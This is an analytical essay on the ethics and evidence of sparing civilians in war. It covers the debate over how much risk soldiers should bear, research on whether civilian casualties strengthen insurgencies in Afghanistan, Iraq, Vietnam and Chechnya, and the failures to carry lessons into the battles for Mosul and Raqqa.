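The orders could still have been right even if they led to some soldiers' deaths, depending on how much danger soldiers ought to accept to spare civilians. The philosopher David Luban points out in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011) that the law gives no figure. It requires attackers to do what is feasible without saying how dangerous a feasible step may be.

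In 2009, with Israel's war in Gaza in mind, two pairs of writers debated in the New York Review of Books how much risk soldiers should take to spare civilians. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, had proposed that soldiers should take risks for their own state's civilians and for people in territory it effectively controls. Elsewhere, they argued, protecting soldiers comes before sparing the other side's civilians, because a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and the state must be able to justify putting him in danger.

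Margalit and Walzer (2009), in *Israel*, rejected this ranking. They imagined Hezbollah fighters seizing an Israeli kibbutz. In successive versions, the people trapped inside are Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields. Soldiers seem to owe the same care in every version, so Margalit and Walzer concluded that nationality cannot matter.

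Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books that an army should accept burdens to protect civilians, but that these need not include danger to its soldiers. Israel, for example, had dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning calls. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, because they are old or ill or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which will probably put soldiers at risk. A patrol that waits outside an Afghan compound to see who lives there takes this kind of risk.

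The political scientist Shlomo Avineri brought Afghanistan into the debate, saying he had yet to see any American argue that the United States should take as much care of Afghan lives as of lives in Manhattan. Margalit and Walzer replied that they were not asking for that. In their view, a state owes its own citizens protection from everyone, but it owes foreigners protection from the dangers its own attacks create.

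Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine supports the American soldiers less than one might expect. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) wrote that foreign troops in Afghanistan were there to protect Afghan civilians and their government, which had effective control of some of the areas where the troops fought. Their doctrine therefore applied to only some periods of the war. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, objected that the two sides were fighting over that control. This fits Marjah, but it also helps the soldiers' case, because Kasher and Yadlin would put the soldiers first where there was no effective control.

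Their other argument is closer to the soldiers' complaint. They held that a state needs a compelling reason to endanger a soldier, and that by then the fighting in Afghanistan had nothing to do with directly defending Americans. One reply is that American soldiers were volunteers. A reader of The New York Review of Books contrasted them with Israel's conscripts and called death or injury an occupational risk for professionals. But volunteering does not mean accepting every risk, and a soldier can still ask whether a particular one is worth taking.

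Luban compares the risks by dividing the extra danger that a distant attack creates for civilians by the danger it spares the soldiers. In an invented example, bombing a compound raises a family's chance of being killed by 40 percentage points, while holding back raises each soldier's by 5. The ratio is eight, and Luban would call the bombing wrong because it treats a soldier's life as worth far more than a civilian's. If the figures were 5 for the family and 40 for the soldiers, he would object much less. He admits that nobody can calculate this in a firefight. He also points out that an army can sometimes go around a building instead of attacking it, as McChrystal wanted.

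Some soldiers accepted such demands. Luban asked four US Army officers who taught ethics at West Point, three of them majors who had fought in Iraq, whether soldiers must take extra risks for civilians. All four thought they must take some, and two insisted that a soldier's life was worth no more than a civilian's. Luban concedes that ethics teachers are an unrepresentative sample.

Walzer's standard is that soldiers should accept "some risk". Officers should look for a way to carry out the mission that harms fewer civilians, then judge whether the added danger to their men is acceptable. McChrystal's directive, with its exception for self-defence, set roughly the same standard. By that standard, the men at Ganjgal should have had their artillery and smoke, and Kasher and Yadlin would have had little reason to disagree. The case of the lieutenant in the poppy field is harder. Walzer would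 want him to look for another way to deal with the sniper, while Kasher and Yadlin might allow the strike if Marjah was not under effective control.

McChrystal mostly avoided this dispute by arguing that restraint would make his troops safer in the long run. Even if he was right, a patrol that held its fire in July took a risk that might spare a different patrol an ambush in September. The soldiers who took that risk might never benefit from it, which helps explain why so many of them distrusted his argument.

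### How the complaints reached the orders

Petraeus inherited these complaints when he replaced McChrystal. He was unlikely to throw out the directive, since he had been involved in approving it as head of Central Command. At his confirmation hearing on 29 June 2010, he promised to keep reducing civilian deaths. But he also told senators that he was "keenly aware" of troops' concerns about how officers applied the rules and would look very hard at the issue, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Nomination of General David H. Petraeus* (2010). He had already talked to Karzai and two Afghan ministers about supporting troops in trouble, and he said they fully agreed with him.

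From the start, Petraeus treated the problem mainly as one of how the rules were applied. U.S. Central Command reported that he did not intend to revise the rules of engagement but thought some processes had become "a bit too bureaucratic". A review then found that many junior officers had applied the rule on striking buildings too rigidly, according to a Guardian report quoted in Truthdig's *Petraeus Fires Off First Set of Guidelines to Troops in Afghanistan*. Petraeus later emphasised the extra limits that commanders had added. Both explanations could be true, because junior officers who expected a strike to be refused had little reason to request one.

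Pressure also came from Washington, where critics in Congress said the restrictions, "perceived or not", had put American forces at unnecessary risk, according to the Reuters report *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* in The Irish Times. Petraeus partly met their concerns in his August 2010 directive, which banned subordinate commanders from adding limits of their own. The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war* described the change as relaxing the rules "around the edges", although the released text was in some ways stricter than McChrystal's. The ban dealt with the layers of approval, but it could do less about an officer who might still refuse a permitted strike for fear of ending his career.

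Experience in the field created pressure to loosen the orders as well as tighten them. Soldiers' complaints reached the top fairly quickly, through reporters who lived with their units and through members of Congress. Afghan villagers, who relied mainly on Karzai, the UN and human rights groups, had waited years for the first serious changes.

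## Do civilian casualties strengthen an insurgency?

McChrystal promised his troops that restraint would make them safer in the long run, because he believed that killing civilians creates insurgents faster than fighting removes them. He called this "insurgent math." As Hastings recorded it, every innocent person killed produced ten new enemies. McChrystal also applied the idea to fighters. According to The American Conservative, he said at a briefing in Berlin that two or more insurgents would replace each one who died. In his written guidance of August 2009, he argued that a group of ten insurgents that loses two may grow to twenty rather than shrink to eight, because the dead men's relatives want vengeance, and may grow further if civilians died too. *McChrystal Defines The Mission* (2009) quotes him as writing that "the math works against an attrition mindset."

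Nobody had measured any of these numbers, but most senior officers in Afghanistan shared the conviction behind them by then. According to U.S. Central Command, Petraeus wrote in his own directive, "Every Afghan civilian death diminishes our cause." But Lieutenant General David Deptula of the US Air Force doubted that far fewer civilian casualties would bring "game changing results on the political battlefield", according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. A soldier near Kandahar told McChrystal that the more the troops restrained themselves, the stronger the insurgency got. McChrystal conceded that his forces had probably made no progress in that area, but answered that "fire costs you".

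The soldier's view was not foolish. Violence can frighten people into obedience as well as anger them, and armies have often counted on that. The commanders' belief also bundles together several claims, which predict different things:

- **Revenge.** Relatives and neighbours of the victims join the insurgents or help them. Attacks should then rise near the place where people died, and rise slowly, because new fighters need time to become useful.
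- **Propaganda.** Insurgents recruit on the news of the deaths. Attacks should rise in places far from the incident as well.
- **Information.** Villagers stop telling soldiers where the bombs are. Attacks should rise within days, and they should fall when insurgents are the ones who kill civilians.
- **Political support.** People turn against the foreign force and the government it protects, which may weaken both for years without producing any particular attack.

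Violence may also drop for a while after an attack that kills bystanders, because the attack may have killed a bomb-maker too. Soldiers may take more risks with civilian lives when the target is important.

### One extra attack, or six?

Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested these predictions with ISAF's own records in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*. They used the tracking cell's data on 4,077 civilians killed or wounded between January 2009 and March 2010, and reports of 24,937 clashes, roadside bombs and other attacks. They split the 15 months into two-week periods and checked whether attacks in a district rose after ISAF had hurt civilians there.

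The main difficulty was that heavy fighting produces both civilian casualties and further attacks, so the two would be correlated even if no Afghan had ever sought revenge. The researchers dealt with this in two ways.

One set of comparisons relied on the role of chance in civilian casualties. Whether a mortar shell hits an empty room or a family is partly chance, and that chance is unrelated to the insurgents' plans for next month. The data supported this assumption. The district, the month and the recent level of violence accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in attacks, but only about 3 percent of the variation in the casualties ISAF caused. A placebo test also checked whether *future* casualties "predicted" present attacks. Since next month's deaths cannot cause this month's attacks, any such link would mean that something else was driving both. The test found no such link for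 the casualties ISAF caused, but it did find one for those the insurgents caused, so the results for insurgent-caused casualties are less trustworthy.

The other approach was matching. The researchers grouped district-periods with similar recent violence, in the same quarter of the year and with the same ethnic make-up, then compared those where ISAF had hurt more civilians with those where it had hurt fewer or none. The matched districts looked alike before the incident. Afterwards, those where ISAF had hurt civilians had more attacks. The difference peaked about 14 weeks later, and violence stayed higher for up to six months.

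The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. *Time* reported in July 2010 that an average ISAF incident, which killed or wounded two Afghans, led to six more clashes over the next six weeks. But Condra and colleagues revised the paper behind that well-known figure in October, and its abstract and conclusion now give one extra attack in a district of average size, about 83,000 people. The figure of six remains only in the introduction, apparently by oversight.

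Even one extra attack per incident may be an overestimate. The paper's matched estimate is 0.03 more attacks per 1,000 residents for each casualty per 1,000 residents. Both rates use the same population, so this is 0.03 more attacks per casualty, or 0.06 for an incident with two casualties. If that is the average for each two-week period, such an incident leads to about a fifth of an extra attack over six weeks. A separate estimate in the paper, of about one more roadside bomb over two months for every ten casualties, is of the same order of magnitude.

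The evidence is also stronger for roadside bombs than for attacks overall. In the comparisons that relied on luck, civilian casualties caused by ISAF led to more roadside bombs but had no clear effect on attacks overall. The researchers prefer the result for bombs because insurgents decide when to plant them, whereas a firefight may start because ISAF sought one out. That is reasonable, but the result for all attacks still depends on the matching.

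#### Why the researchers chose revenge

Attacks rose slowly, which counts against the information explanation. They rose in the district where people had been hurt but not noticeably in neighbouring districts, which counts against the propaganda explanation. Almost all of the rise came in areas with a majority of Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban mainly recruited. Condra and colleagues concluded that the cause was revenge, and pointed to a Pashtun code of honour that obliges a man to avenge his family.

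This fits what elders told Kolenda in 2007. Kolenda and colleagues recount that men felt ashamed and honour-bound to take revenge when soldiers killed or wounded women and children, or searched their homes. The elders also complained that families lost their breadwinners and that fighting pushed up food prices. A casualty count would leave out some of these reasons for revenge, such as the searches.

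The evidence against the propaganda explanation is weaker than the researchers suggest. They compared each district with its neighbours and adjusted for anything that affected the whole country in a given month. If a strike like the one at Granai had angered Afghans and increased attacks across the country, this adjustment would have removed the effect from the results. The method can therefore detect local anger, but it would miss nearly all of the kind of national outrage that worried Karzai.

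Felter had advised McChrystal and Petraeus, and the US Air Force paid for part of the research. These interests conflict, since McChrystal's orders limited what the Air Force could do. *Time*'s headline, "McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks", overstated the study, because the researchers estimated what happened after civilians were hurt and did not test the directive itself.

### More attacks after air strikes, whoever died

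In *Bombing to Lose?* (2014), the political scientist Jason Lyall used US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 air strikes and shows of force in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011. He compared places that aircraft had bombed with similar places they had not, over varying distances and lengths of time. Insurgent attacks rose markedly after a strike and stayed higher for at least 90 days, which fits McChrystal's sum, but whether civilians had died made little difference to the insurgents' response.

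Lyall's explanation is that insurgents attack soon after a bombing to protect their reputation by proving that they can still fight. If the Taliban in a valley do nothing, villagers may conclude that the group is finished and stop hiding its fighters or paying it taxes. The Taliban have this motive even if the bomb killed only fighters, or nobody.

This result and that of Condra and colleagues could both be correct, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies looked at largely different events. Air strikes accounted for only about 6 percent of the women and children ISAF killed or injured in Condra's data. Artillery and mortars accounted for 35 percent, small arms and other direct fire for 21, and road accidents for 16. Most air strikes caused no recorded civilian casualties, so the average rise after a strike must come mainly from something other than civilian harm. A Pashtun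 family may take revenge for a son shot at a checkpoint, while the local Taliban commander may have other reasons for responding to a bombing.

Poor records could also explain part of the difference. If many strikes recorded as harmless in fact killed civilians, strikes recorded as harmless and those recorded as harmful would seem to have similar consequences even if revenge were common. But if every dead civilian produced ten enemies, the deadliest strikes should stand out despite the poor records, and Lyall did not find that.

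The two explanations lead to different orders. If revenge drives the attacks, ISAF could have kept bombing as often as before, provided it hit fewer civilians. If reputation drives them, even a strike that hits no civilians brings retaliation, and only fewer strikes would help. McChrystal's directive partly addressed both, since it limited strikes on houses altogether. The number of strikes rose steeply after Petraeus took command, according to World Politics Review, although he told officers to make sure that no civilians were present. If Lyall is right, those extra strikes brought retaliation even when no civilians were there.

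### Asking people whom they support

Attacks measure people's views only indirectly, but asking people directly is harder, because a villager in Helmand has good reason not to tell a stranger that he supports the Taliban or ISAF. To avoid this problem, Lyall, Blair and Imai used an endorsement experiment in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces (*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, 2013).

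An interviewer asks one group whether they favour some ordinary reform, such as changes to the prisons. A second group is also told that ISAF supports the reform, and a third that the Taliban support it. People are assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should on average hold the same views about prisons. If approval is lower in the second group than in the first, ISAF's name must have put people off. Villagers never have to say what they think of ISAF, and nobody can infer it from any one person's answer.

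The researchers then compared people who reported that ISAF or the Taliban had harmed them. People harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more. The Taliban hurt far more people, but those it harmed did not support ISAF any more as a result. A likely reason is that villagers excused the Taliban as their own and judged ISAF's troops as foreigners, though they may also have blamed ISAF for bringing the war to them.

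The experiment randomised the endorsements but could not randomise the harm, so some of the hostility may have come before the injury. A man who already hated ISAF may have been more likely to blame it for a death, or to live where it fought hardest. There was also some evidence that small aid programmes for people ISAF had harmed won back much, but not all, of the lost support. If that holds up, attitudes were not fixed by a code of honour, and what ISAF did after a mistake also affected them.

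### Iraq and the telephone tip

Condra and colleagues repeated their Afghan analysis on Iraq, using almost five years of data on about 169,000 attacks. They found no significant effect of civilian casualties on later violence. If anything, the matched comparison suggested that attacks fell after coalition forces killed civilians, but the districts it compared had not matched well beforehand.

Condra and Shapiro got a different result in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2010), which looked at Iraq week by week. In an average Sunni district, a typical coalition incident that killed two civilians led to about 0.6 more attacks in the following week. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks on the coalition fell by about 0.4 in the week after an average incident. Two-week periods were apparently too long to detect such a brief effect.

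Such a quick reaction in both directions suggests that information is the mechanism. Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro later tested this directly in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), using declassified records of the tips that Iraqis gave to coalition forces. Iraqis gave fewer tips after the coalition killed civilians and more after insurgents did. This is probably the best evidence for any single mechanism, because the researchers could observe whether villagers shared information instead of inferring it from the bombs.

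Condra and colleagues suggest that insurgents in the two wars had different needs. Iraq's insurgency was mostly urban, with many neighbours to see a man bury a bomb and many soldiers nearby to act on a tip, so the insurgents depended on civilians keeping quiet. Rural Afghanistan had too few foreign troops to act on many tips. The Taliban were instead short of men willing to fight, so gaining recruits among bereaved relatives mattered more to them than civilians' silence. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and two wars are too few to test it. The casualty data also differed, since the Iraqi figures relied mainly on press reports and counted only deaths, while ISAF's included the wounded.

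The contrast is awkward for commanders because American officers had brought counterinsurgency from Iraq to Afghanistan as a tested method. Shapiro told *Time* that one should be careful about relying on Iraq's experience to guide policy in Afghanistan. Both wars gave reasons to protect civilians, but the reasons differed, as did the periods over which they applied.

### Vietnam and Chechnya

Two studies of Vietnam found that bombing helped the insurgents. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, used monthly American assessments of who controlled each hamlet in South Vietnam. Hamlets that American aircraft bombed in 1969 tended to shift toward the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. This may be because the Americans bombed hamlets that were already shifting that way. The researchers adjusted for earlier levels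 of control, which helps but cannot rule this out.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found an unusually good way around the problem in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). American officials in Vietnam fed answers to a questionnaire about each hamlet into a computer, which calculated a security score and rounded it to a grade. Planners used the grades in deciding where to bomb. Two hamlets with nearly identical scores could therefore get different grades, and the one with the worse grade would receive more bombs. Since the hamlets were otherwise alike, any later difference between them should come from the bombing. The more heavily bombed hamlets saw more communist military and political activity, weaker local government and less participation in non-communist civic groups.

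This evidence is stronger than that of any of the Afghan studies, because the choice of who was bombed was close to random. The study also covers political support, which attack counts miss. But it measures the effect of bombing as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the deaths from that of destroyed houses and crops or of people being driven from their land.

Chechnya is the main contrary case. Russian forces shelled Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005, often with no particular target. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall compared shelled villages with similar ones that had not been shelled. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others. Insurgents did not retaliate more from villages where the shells had killed more people or destroyed more property.

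This result would not have surprised the soldier near Kandahar. Some villagers may have feared another barrage enough to keep the rebels out, and others may have had nothing left to give the rebels. Russia had a large army in a small territory and little interest in winning consent, so survivors had few chances to take revenge. The result refutes the claim that killing civilians always strengthens an insurgency, but it does not show that killing them generally weakens one.

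More recent writing has added arguments but has not settled the question. *Operational Errors and Civilian Casualties* (2025), an article in Small Wars Journal, argues that mistaken strikes and night raids in Afghanistan fuelled insurgent propaganda and eroded legitimacy. The Soufan Center's *Airstrikes Alone Are Not a Panacea Against Terrorist Groups in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) argues that selective strikes deter armed groups there and disrupt their command, at least for a time. Neither makes the comparison needed to decide between them, between places that suffered strikes and similar places that did not.

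### How much, for how long, and where

The measured effect in Afghanistan was real but small. ISAF caused less than 14 percent of the casualties in Condra's data, or at most about 570 people, in perhaps 285 incidents of average size. If each incident led to one extra attack, revenge would explain about 1 percent of the violence in those 15 months. Even if the effect continued at the same rate for half a year, the share would be about 5 percent.

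This weakens the bargain that McChrystal offered his troops. If a patrol could escape serious danger by calling in a strike that would hurt two civilians, the strike might lead to perhaps one more attack, or a fraction of one, on some unit in the district over the next six weeks. A commander who counted only his own soldiers' lives might well order it. If the patrol could leave safely without the strike, he would have reason to hold back, because the strike would add a small later risk without making his soldiers any safer now.

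The strategic case therefore depends heavily on effects that nobody has measured well. Kolenda and colleagues judged "with high confidence" that civilian harm contributed significantly to the Taliban's growth, above all in 2002–04 and 2006–08, before reliable data existed. They also believe, though they have not measured it, that harm accumulates until the damage is irreversible, and that ISAF's reforms came too late to undo it. If they are right, most people who were going to turn against the coalition had already done so by 2009, so studies that begin that year would find only a small effect from each additional death.

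The effect varied in timing as much as in size. Iraqis reacted within a week, while in Afghan districts the reaction took about three months to peak. A commander on a six-month tour who watched his own district could have seen the effect in Iraq. In Afghanistan, he might have gone home before the worst of it, leaving a successor who didn't know what had caused the bombs. This may be one reason commanders learned the lesson so slowly from field experience. McChrystal gave his orders a year before the first version of Condra's study appeared, acting on a belief that later evidence partly supported but could have contradicted.

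### Restraint without a strategic reason

A commander can hold fire because killing civilians would hurt his campaign, or because it would wrong the civilians. In Afghanistan, both reasons usually applied. In a war fought only from the air against a group with no local population to win over, killing civilians may not hurt the campaign, which would leave only the moral reason to hold fire.

The strategic reason for restraint has the practical advantage of appealing to officers who care mainly about winning, but it makes the protection of civilians depend on how much retaliation analysts measure. If an analyst reports that deaths in some valley bring no retaliation, the strategic argument for sparing people there disappears, and if the Chechen result applied, the argument would favor not sparing them. In *Calibrating violence* (2022), Thomas Gregory describes how coalition forces in Afghanistan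 "sought to weaponise" the counting of civilian casualties. The tracking cell probably saved lives, but coalition forces could use its records to find out how much harm the campaign could bear as well as how to prevent harm.

Several reasons for restraint hold even if civilian casualties don't strengthen the insurgency. The law forbids indiscriminate shelling whether it raises or lowers the number of attacks. Identifying targets carefully helps the mission in any war, since a missile fired at a family mistaken for fighters kills no fighters. Such mistakes were common in Afghanistan, so a good deal of restraint hinders the mission little or not at all. Allies and voters at home may also object to civilian deaths, even if the local population is too frightened to.

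The hardest cases are those where an attack would hit a real enemy, the law would allow it, and nobody would retaliate for the bystanders, so the only reason left to hold fire is moral. Margalit and Walzer's argument still applies in full, because it rests on what an army owes to people it puts in danger, regardless of whether their brothers would plant bombs. But a general who holds fire for that reason cannot tell his soldiers that taking the risk will make them safer later. He has to ask them to accept it for the sake of strangers, and his superiors have to be willing to back him when it goes wrong.

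## Why were the Afghan lessons lost in Mosul and Raqqa?

In April 2013, while ISAF was still fighting in Afghanistan, Larry Lewis warned in a paper for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis that American forces might not carry what they had learned there about sparing civilians into the next war. He cited the earlier experience of Iraq, where shootings at checkpoints and near convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 alone. The command there later complained that it had too few nonlethal weapons and too little training with them. Those lessons did not seem to reach Afghanistan, where ISAF had to learn for itself that soldiers needed better ways to warn drivers.

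The other precedent was Libya, where NATO ran the 2011 air campaign while also running ISAF. Lewis nevertheless found that the Afghan lessons about air strikes had not reached the countries taking part. He cited only the minutes of one briefing, which is thin evidence, but critics outside the military had noticed something similar. The Nation's *Dead Civilians in Libya, Afghanistan* describes an Afghan case in which ISAF made a false claim about a killing, then investigated, apologised to the village and offered amends. The article calls it "hard to believe" that NATO had not done such simple things in Libya.

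Lewis argued that the lessons were lost because the people who had pushed the changes through, at ISAF and on the Joint Staff, worked only on Afghanistan. Nobody was responsible for reducing civilian harm across all American operations. He recommended that the military appoint someone, but it had not done so by the time American aircraft were bombing Mosul and Raqqa.

### Air power for other people's infantry

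Islamic State (ISIS) held both Mosul, in Iraq, and Raqqa, in Syria. According to a RAND brief, the United States followed a "limited liability, limited risk" strategy, in which Iraqi and Syrian forces fought on the ground and a US-led coalition (the Coalition) mainly supplied air power. Iraqi forces retook Mosul between October 2016 and July 2017. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia, took Raqqa between June and October 2017.

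This meant that the patrol leader outside the house in Mosul was an Iraqi. In Afghanistan he was often an ISAF soldier, and McChrystal could tell him to walk away from a gunman. American officers writing for NDU Press (2018) described their job as influencing Iraqi forces "without any authority" over them. They could refuse an Iraqi officer a bomb, but they couldn't order him to leave.

They also had reasons to approve requests quickly. By late December 2016 the Iraqis were stuck in eastern Mosul and losing many men. On 26 December Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the Coalition's commander, issued a tactical directive that sent advisers closer to the front. Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated Press report, describes an Iraqi general calling one of these advisers, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, to say that his men were under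 mortar fire. Browning then phoned to ask for the source to be found and destroyed. Such requests used to go "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad", he said. Some advisers could now call in air strikes without going through a strike cell, the headquarters team that checks and approves them.

Commanders had already passed other decisions to lower ranks. The New Arab's *US relax rules on bombing IS in civilian areas* reported that officers in Baghdad no longer needed approval from a four-star general at Central Command for strikes that put civilians at high risk. A Coalition spokesman told the AP that the December directive had adjusted the rules of engagement, but the Pentagon denied any change, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*. The dispute may have been about terminology. McChrystal had also changed how officers applied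 the rules of engagement without changing the rules themselves, though he did so to make strikes rarer.

Removing layers of approval does not necessarily make strikes careless. Petraeus removed some in 2010, but he also required the approving officer to establish that no civilians were present. Public accounts of Townsend's directive mention no such requirement.

### The house in al-Jadida

On the morning of 17 March 2017, two ISIS snipers on the upper floor of a house in al-Jadida, a district of western Mosul, were firing at Iraqi commandos. According to Brigadier General Matthew Isler's *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017), two Iraqi commanders approved a request for a strike, which went to the Coalition's strike cell in Erbil. Staff there reviewed intelligence on the area and older reports of where civilians lived. The officer in charge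 chose a GBU-38, a 500-pound-class guided bomb, with a delayed fuse to keep the blast on the upper floor. Later analysis suggested that the bomb should have damaged no more than a fifth of the building.

The bomb went through the roof at 8:24, and the house collapsed. It killed the snipers, 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. Another 36 people may have been inside. ISIS had driven families out of their homes nearby, and the owner of the house, a well-known neighbour, had invited them in.

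Isler concluded that the bomb had set off a much larger store of ISIS explosives at the back of the upper floor. His team found residues that the bomb could not have left, and the crater was at the opposite end of the house from where the bomb had entered. The Associated Press' *9,000-plus died in battle for Mosul* reports that survivors and witnesses said ISIS had put no explosives there. The physical evidence seems stronger, since people packed in downstairs might not have known what was above them, but the Coalition was investigating itself. A military file published by the monitoring group Airwars (2022) lists early counts of 61 dead from the Iraqi army, at least 137 bodies from rescuers, and up to 520 dead from local claims.

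Isler found the strike lawful because the approving officer did not know about the civilians or the explosives and could not have predicted either. Iraqi soldiers had watched the house for three days without seeing any civilians. Bad weather had kept drones from filming for the last two days, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Pentagon investigation claims toll is result of secondary explosion*.

The Afghan directives had dealt with this kind of ignorance. Allen had told troops to presume that civilians were present wherever people lived, and NATO had told pilots in 2012 not to bomb homes. An officer in Erbil under those orders would have found it much harder to approve a bomb against two snipers, although he might have argued that the Iraqis were in serious danger. This request went through a strike cell, so the shortcut of December 2016 was not to blame. The staff did their checks, which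 did not require them to know who was downstairs.

Afterwards, the AP reported, the fighting stopped for three weeks, and Iraqi special forces could no longer call in strikes on buildings, only on gardens and roads beside the target. Advisers and Iraqi officers renamed their WhatsApp group from "killing daesh 24/7" to "scaring daesh 24/7", using an Arabic name for ISIS. When the fighting resumed, Iraqi officers said, they went back to the old way, and the group's name was changed back.

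Townsend recalled a more lasting change. He told TIME that his staff began looking for hostages and saw people being herded into buildings, windows boarded up and doors welded shut. The Coalition then avoided striking those places. Some of these signs had probably been visible before, he said, "but we hadn't noticed them". Lewis had recommended this kind of watching in 2013.

### Counting from the air and on the ground

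The Coalition reported far fewer civilian deaths than anyone else did. In Raqqa the main outside count came from Amnesty International, whose researchers worked in the ruins, and Airwars, which analysed reports remotely.

| Battle | Who counted | What they counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | Coalition | Civilians killed by its strikes | 326 |
| Mosul | Associated Press | Civilians killed by Coalition or Iraqi bombardment | At least 3,200 |
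| Raqqa | Coalition | Civilians killed by its strikes and artillery | 178 |
| Raqqa | Amnesty International and Airwars | Deaths verified on the ground | 641 |
| Raqqa | Amnesty International and Airwars | Estimated civilians killed by the Coalition | 1,600 |

For Mosul, the AP compared a list of 9,606 names from the city's morgue with records from Airwars, Amnesty International, Iraq Body Count and the UN. The AP's best-known figure, 9,000 to 11,000 dead, includes people killed by ISIS and probably some fighters, since the AP could confirm only about 4,200 of the names as civilians. The 3,200 in the table includes deaths from Iraqi artillery as well as Coalition bombs, so the Coalition's share must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

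*Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022) reports that the two groups verified 641 deaths in Raqqa and also gathered 1,000 names. The higher estimate depends more on reports that nobody could check at the site, but the verified deaths alone are more than three times the Coalition's figure.

The Coalition relied on drone footage, cameras on its weapons and what pilots saw. At the time of the al-Jadida strike, two officers in Kuwait were handling every allegation from Iraq and Syria. The team later grew to seven, but none of them went into Mosul or asked the morgue for its data. By the end of September 2017, the Coalition's headquarters had received 1,266 reports of civilian casualties in the two countries. It had accepted 194 as credible and still had 519 open (CJTF-OIR, 2022).

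In *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*, Townsend (2017) defended the rejections. His command had assessed 270 allegations from Airwars and found 258 not credible. It had no record of a strike nearby in 119 cases, and another 60 were too vague about the date and place to check. Those are fair reasons for doubt if the strike records were complete. The other 79 lacked enough evidence or were still under review, so it might have been more cautious to call them unresolved.

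The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested the Coalition's claims in a 2017 article for the New York Times Magazine, which Muckraker Farm's *The Uncounted* carries in extract. Over 18 months of reporting, they visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq, interviewed witnesses and studied satellite images. They found that about one strike in five had killed a civilian, while the Coalition's own totals to September 2017 imply about one in 140. Khan and Gopal looked at inhabited towns and city districts, so their rate would be too high for strikes on open desert, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

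Officially, the military accepted a report of civilian deaths if it was more likely than not that its operation had caused them. In Raqqa, officials wanted something closer to a "smoking gun", according to *Civilian Casualties*, a RAND essay that the activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently republished. For example, after American aircraft bombed a former school before the battle, officials studied images of the rubble, saw no clear evidence of civilians and dismissed the reports. Human Rights Watch went there, talked to survivors and collected the names of 40 dead. The RAND team saw the same pattern dozens of times.

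The Coalition relied on overhead video, which can't show who is under a collapsed building, so it was worst at finding the kind of deaths most common in a city. ISAF's joint teams had inspected sites in Afghanistan, but the Coalition said it lacked the resources to do the same in Mosul, although an AP reporter visited the morgue there six times in six weeks.

### Files that nobody compared

In 2021 Khan published a study of more than 1,300 of the military's own casualty assessments, which the New York Times had obtained through public records requests and a lawsuit. She found flawed intelligence, mistaken identifications and civilians whom surveillance had missed. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and few included any attempt to identify causes or lessons. RAND researchers wrote in *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (Foreign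 Policy, 2022) that her findings also suggested the Defense Department did too little to learn from its failures.

A file published by Airwars shows how hard it could be to learn from a single strike. An officer wanted video of a 27 December 2016 attack on a car-bomb workshop. He asked the squadron and searched a military website, but neither a drone nor the aircraft had recorded any. That left Coalition staff without the video they normally relied on to flag possible civilian casualties.

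RAND had reached similar conclusions before Khan's 2021 articles, in an assessment that Congress ordered. The research for *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) was finished in February 2021. Lewis was a co-author, and Isler, by then retired, reviewed the work. The team found that the cells handling civilian casualties often consisted of junior staff with no formal training. Officers treated each investigation as a separate event, and the people involved in a strike often never saw the findings. Michael McNerney, who led the team, called the data management "a hot mess" in Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022). Spreadsheets were scattered over various shared drives, and one official had to fly to another country to fetch a database.

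Sewall and Lewis complained in 2010 that investigations often left out facts needed for learning. A Joint Staff review found the same fault in 2018, and McNerney and colleagues found it again. The Joint Staff review also calculated that outside reports had revealed 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Defense Department identified between 2015 and 2017, a period when Townsend was accusing Airwars of relying on questionable sources.

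### Why so many died in Raqqa

The Pentagon also asked RAND to study the battle of Raqqa. RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* found that the Defense Department had followed policies that went beyond what the law of war requires, and did not accuse the Coalition of breaking that law, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). But the RAND report traced much of the harm to decisions made before pilots saw their targets.

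The Coalition set out to annihilate the ISIS fighters in Raqqa rather than drive them out. It encircled the city, which made it much more dangerous for civilians to leave. It had also done too little to weaken ISIS positions beforehand, so the fighters could fall back into crowded districts. The United States had few intelligence sources in the city, and aircraft could not detect families in basements.

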